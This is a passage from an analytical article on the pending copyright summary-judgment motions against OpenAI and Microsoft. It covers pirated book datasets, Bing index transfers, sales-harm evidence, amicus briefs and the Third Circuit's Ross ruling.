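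OpenAI's staff called the two resulting collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen2", and the company renamed them "Books1" and "Books2" in its GPT-3 research paper. OpenAI deleted the files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns, and the authors say these are the only training collections it has ever deleted. The motion also covers a second pirate source. Its name is hidden in the public version, but Microsoft's reply identifies it as Books3, which researchers later used to test how much of each book Llama had memorized.

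The authors compare OpenAI to the teenagers who downloaded music from Napster in the 2000s. Courts held that those users had no fair use defence, because they were getting for free what they would ordinarily have had to buy. The authors say a later good use can't excuse the first copy. They rely on *Texaco*, in which the Second Circuit said a newspaper couldn't fill its reporters' shelves with photocopied books on journalism just because its business is news reporting.

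Microsoft answers that Napster's users wanted to listen to songs, whereas OpenAI downloaded books to convert them into tokens for training. PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026) quotes Microsoft's description of an LLM as "not a book machine. It is an everything machine." Microsoft intends this description to help its case, but an "everything machine" can also make books, which is what worries the authors.

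In its September brief, Microsoft also argued that the courts in the leading fair use cases gave no weight to where the copies came from. That is true, but none of those courts had to decide whether a pirated copy would have changed the result. Google scanned books that libraries already owned, and Accolade and Connectix had bought the products they reverse-engineered.

In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine had knowingly used a stolen manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs, and the Supreme Court counted this against it. Microsoft replies that the Court has since doubted, in *Google v. Oracle*, whether bad faith has any role in fair use. It also quotes Pierre Leval's line that copyright "is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved".

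Market harm from the downloads depends heavily on how the court describes the conduct. OpenAI's failure to buy a copy of each of the 194 books would have cost the authors and their publishers perhaps $4,000 in total, at $20 a book. But the fourth factor also covers the harm if the conduct became widespread. Widespread "downloading books for free instead of paying" would ruin the book trade, while lost sales from "downloading books to train an LLM" would remain small because only a few dozen companies could ever do it.

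The authors try to close this gap with evidence that OpenAI's downloads encouraged other piracy. Their expert Mark Seeley says piracy costs authors hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and quotes shadow libraries saying they "were dying" before AI companies asked them for data. This is a better argument than the one about lost purchases, though the libraries have an interest in sounding important to the AI industry.

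Judge Chhabria excused Meta's downloads because their only purpose was training. The authors say that OpenAI put its copies to several other uses, including keeping some as an archive. Most of the evidence is redacted, but if it supports their claim, Judge Stein could follow Chhabria's reasoning and still reject the defence for those copies.

### The Bing index

Microsoft says it had nothing to do with acquiring the LibGen books, which is a strong defence to direct liability for those downloads. That defence doesn't apply to the authors' distribution claim, which concerns Microsoft's own actions.

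That claim is partly about Bing. A search engine works from an index, a stored copy of the web pages its software has visited. Microsoft acknowledges giving OpenAI portions of Bing's index at OpenAI's request. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026), the publishers allege that Microsoft handed over a copy of the index between 2019 and 2022 under the code name Project Taxi. They also allege that Microsoft then built and ran a web crawler for OpenAI, called Project Mango, and told staff to keep it secret. Redactions hide what OpenAI paid and how many pages the crawler collected.

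In their October brief, the authors argue that Microsoft gave OpenAI copies of their books in exchange for something valuable, and that handing over a complete, unchanged book doesn't transform it. They had already compared such transfers to a bootlegger selling books to a customer who claims to be a student. Even a good educational purpose on the customer's part wouldn't excuse the bootlegger. The precedent is a 1991 New York case that the copy shop Kinko's lost after selling students packets of photocopied book chapters.

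Microsoft has three answers. The first, a factual one, is that even if the authors' expert did find eight works in one portion and 24 in the other, those are only about 4% and 11% of the 212 books. The low numbers would limit how many authors could win on this claim but wouldn't defeat it, because each book that Microsoft passed on could be a separate infringement.

Second, Microsoft argues that the transfer was a step in training and shares training's purpose. The authors' expert conceded that the transfer was part of training "if you define 'training' broadly as contributing to a final product model". OpenAI used the early portions for experiments on whether web pages would improve its models. Microsoft compares this to Meta's early tests of books, which Judge Chhabria called a reasonable first step toward training.

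Finally, Microsoft says that Bing's software crawls the whole web and doesn't seek out pirate sites, so it wouldn't matter if the index had picked up some pirated books. This is a convincing defense of building the index, which courts have long allowed for search. It is a less convincing defense of the transfer, because Microsoft made the copies to help people find web pages and then supplied them to a partner for a different purpose.

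The authors invoke section 106(3) of the copyright statute, which covers the right to distribute copies "to the public". Microsoft can argue that giving data to one business partner under a private agreement isn't distribution to the public. Judge Stein could also treat the transfer as copying, which doesn't have to involve the public, since OpenAI could hardly have received the index without someone making another copy of it.

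### Could Microsoft have stopped OpenAI?

The authors' last request depends on control and profit. They say Microsoft had the right and ability to supervise OpenAI under three agreements, signed in 2019, 2021 and 2023. The terms they rely on aren't public. They also cite a ruling that being able to block an infringer's access to a service for any reason is evidence of control.

Microsoft replies that OpenAI used books from shadow libraries only to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that it did so before Microsoft gained a contractual right to demand that a model be retrained. If the dates are right, Microsoft couldn't have used that particular right to prevent the training.

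Timing helps Microsoft most with the first downloads, which took place in 2018, before it had invested or signed any of the three agreements. It's hard to see how Microsoft could have supervised them. The authors have a better case on the training of GPT-3, which ran on a computer that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. Whether Microsoft could lawfully have switched that computer off over copyright depends on the contract, and outsiders can't tell because of the redactions.

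### What employees and executives said

Some of the redactions were removed in September. On 18 September, Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft exec said AI scraping was ‘the largest theft of labor’* that the filings revealed a Microsoft executive had called AI scraping the largest theft of labor "in human history". The remark is damaging publicity for Microsoft, which calls the same practice lawful. Its value as evidence depends on who said it and whose scraping they meant. A court can generally use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's own job, so a remark by someone who obtained training data would count for much more than one by an executive in an unrelated business.

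A week later, Bransford (2026), in *Court docs show OpenAI and Microsoft knew book copying was illegal*, pointed to a *Publishers Weekly* article on the unsealed files. According to his summary, employees of both companies knew that their "book piracy operations" were illegal and could harm authors. Bransford is a writer who sides with the authors, and "operations" suggests a joint activity that Microsoft denies. But the authors also say in their brief that OpenAI's employees understood at the time that the books came from an illegal site.

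Other statements concern competition with writers. Tarun Gogineni, whose posts about finishing George R.R. Martin's series are part of the authors' argument about purpose, thought that displacing authors was "acceptable economic disruption". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy, wrote about AI-made books and human authors in May 2020, just before the company released GPT-3, the first model in the case. The plaintiffs call his remark a blunt admission, but its key words are hidden, as are several by Microsoft's scientists. Clark's remark could be more useful than Gogineni's because it shows what OpenAI expected before the release.

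The news publishers say an OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, a co-founder, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall". They also say Satya Nadella testified that companies should license content behind a paywall. His testimony is awkward for Microsoft, whose lawyers argue that no market for training licences deserves legal protection. But Nadella may have been describing good business practice and not the law, and his remark may not apply to most novels, which have never been behind a newspaper's paywall.

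The authors cite Microsoft's 2024 and 2025 proxy statements, the documents a company sends to shareholders before a vote. In them, Microsoft said it doesn't train on data from websites on the Trade Representative's list, which has long included LibGen. This may well be true, since OpenAI trained the models in the case and had used the LibGen books years earlier. But Microsoft has reassured investors about the source of its data while its lawyers tell the court that the source is irrelevant.

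All this evidence may affect damages more than fair use. A copyright owner can choose statutory damages, which a court sets within a fixed range without proof of loss. The range is normally $750 to $30,000 per work, but the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. At that maximum, damages for the 194 books would total $29.1 million, a small sum for either company. For a hypothetical class with 500,000 books, the minimum would be $375 million and the wilful maximum $75 billion. If the authors win and the judge certifies a large class, what OpenAI's employees knew about LibGen could therefore greatly increase the damages.

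### Have the authors lost sales?

In September, Microsoft told the court that the authors were selling "just as many books as they would have" if ChatGPT and Copilot had never come out. A filing of 23 November gave more detail. According to Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software, Microsoft said that print sales of 125 of the authors' books, all published before 2017, had been falling before the two products launched and fell more slowly afterwards.

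Choosing older books makes some sense because it provides several years of sales data before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But book sales usually fall fastest soon after publication and then level off, so the decline would probably slow with age even if AI were taking some of the readers.

Suppose a book sells 100,000 ÷ *t* copies in year *t* after publication. Sales fall 16.7% between years 5 and 6, from 20,000 to 16,667, and 9.1% between years 10 and 11, from 10,000 to 9,091. If competition from AI removed 3% of the sales in year 11, the book would sell 8,818 copies that year, 11.8% fewer than in year 10. The author would have lost 273 sales, even though the decline would be slower than between years 5 and 6.

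The invented figures show only that chatbots could be reducing sales even when the decline slows. To support its stronger claim, about what would have happened without the chatbots, Microsoft needs to estimate the sales it would expect at each book's age. It could compare the books with similar ones that face less competition from AI, or fit a normal sales curve to their earlier years and check whether later sales fell below it. A film adaptation or a new book by the same author can also raise an old book's sales, and with authors this famous, a few such cases could affect the average.

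The comparison also covers only print sales of established books, which leaves out much of the market where the authors say the damage is happening. They cite research on Amazon's Kindle store, where AI-generated books have reached the top of the rankings in several genres, and on the surge of new titles after ChatGPT's release. One of the papers they quote found a "depressive effect" on sales of human-written books.

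The authors' studies have weaknesses too. A list of the 100 bestselling books always has 100 places, so an AI-generated book that enters it must displace another, even if total sales of human-written books are growing. Sales figures are better evidence than rankings, but neither shows how much of the loss came from training on copyrighted books, which the authors need to prove under Judge Chhabria's approach.

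Microsoft's economist, Catherine Tucker, disputes that AI-written books compete with accomplished authors at all. Part of her evidence is that most consumers wouldn't buy an AI-generated book, even at a drastically lower price. But this describes what people would do if they knew AI had written the book, and someone browsing for a cheap thriller may not know. People must be buying AI-generated books if these are reaching the top of the Kindle rankings.

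The authors' main objection is still that they don't need sales figures at all. They also concede, in passing, that the two sides "dispute many facts regarding substitution". The concession weakens their own request for a ruling without a trial, but it could also help them defeat Microsoft's.

On licensing, the authors count more than 120 public agreements between AI companies and content providers, where Microsoft describes a few isolated deals. They say the industry's payments for books total well over $1 billion, but that includes compensation for past use, which fits Microsoft's view that some companies pay because of lawsuits. The authors also point out that the Copyright Clearance Center, whose photocopying licences decided the fourth factor in *Texaco*, now offers licences for AI.

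### The publishers on permission

The news publishers opposed both companies' motions on 23 October. According to the summary of their brief in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argue that training on articles and retrieving them for a chatbot's answers both serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news. That seems right for many retrieved answers, but it is a stretch for training, because a model can't learn from training about news that breaks after the training ends.

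On retrieval, Microsoft argues that the publishers could have opted out. This resembles a claim of implied licence, a permission that a court infers from the owner's conduct. The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system, and that they had objected anyway through their terms of use, by blocking web crawlers and by suing. The lawsuits are useful evidence of objection only for copying that came later. A publisher that blocked Bing's crawler would also have risked disappearing from Bing's search results, so leaving it unblocked isn't a clear sign of consent to Copilot's use of the articles.

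The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deliberately removing copyright notices, which is a separate violation. They say its text extractors stripped the notices from over 99% of the articles. Text extractors normally discard a web page's menus and footer, and the notice is often in the footer, so the high percentage doesn't settle whether the removal was deliberate.

A dispute over how to count the articles could be worth billions of dollars. The publishers want statutory damages for each article, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the total at 10.8 million works. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, the damages would come to $8.1 billion. But the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so the number of works would fall dramatically if the judge considers each day's newspaper a compilation.

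### The government and the other outsiders

The US government took much the same view of training as Microsoft in a statement of interest, a filing in which the government gives its views on a lawsuit to which it isn't a party. The statement doesn't bind the judge and can't supply facts about the authors' sales or Copilot's answers, but it may make a broad ruling for the companies seem less bold.

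On 6 November Judge Stein accepted 56 amicus ("friend of the court") briefs from outsiders, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association of publishers, was among those supporting the plaintiffs.

OpenAI had already published excerpts from 20 filings supporting it, including the government's. Rijo notes that OpenAI left out everything filed for the publishers, so the 20 don't show how opinion was divided, but support for fair use clearly extends well beyond the technology industry. The American Council of the Blind and two library associations signed a joint brief with business groups, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, filed its own. Authors Alliance, which represents writers who favour wide access to their work, took OpenAI's side against the Authors Guild.

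Other filers had a more direct interest, such as the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. The association argued that developers copy works to analyse them, not so that people can consume them. Several filers also attacked the theory of market dilution.

In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag (2026) explained why he thought the case was one of the most important of its kind. Sag, a law professor whose brief OpenAI quoted, is known for the idea of "non-expressive use", which holds that copying by a machine is generally fair if it doesn't deliver the author's original expression to a reader. A count of copied text in chatbot answers is good evidence under that theory, since a reader might receive the expression through those answers.

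The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It agreed that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't. This may be the least comfortable of these positions for Microsoft, because the company could win the ruling it wants on training and still face liability for something Copilot does all the time.

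### The appeal ruling against Ross

On 29 September, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against Ross, the legal search company. The ruling gave the authors a stronger precedent than the trial court's decision, which they had relied on in September, and they cited it in their October brief.

*Ross* undercuts the argument that training is fair use if the product rarely repeats the training material. Ross's tool answered questions by showing users passages from judges' opinions, which anyone may copy. It didn't show them the Westlaw summaries Ross had copied for training, so a search of its answers for that text should have found nothing, yet Ross still failed to establish fair use.

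The ruling has clear limits as a precedent for the authors. The court itself distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI. Unlike Ross, which built a direct rival to Westlaw, OpenAI didn't build a rival to *Cleopatra*. The Third Circuit's decisions also don't bind Judge Stein.

The authors can best use *Ross* to argue that OpenAI built a competitor to books in general, though not to any one title. They can cite the trial court's view that copying to develop a competing product isn't transformative. That comparison depends on evidence about purpose and sales that the two sides already dispute, so the ruling helps the authors more on the law than on the facts.

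### Waiting for Judge Stein

The parties finished most of their written arguments in late November. By 5 December 2026, Judge Stein had not ruled on any of the summary judgment motions and had apparently not set a hearing date. OpenAI asked for oral argument on the cover of its September brief, but a judge can decide such motions without it. His ruling on training will be the first in the Second Circuit and, as Sag points out, the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.
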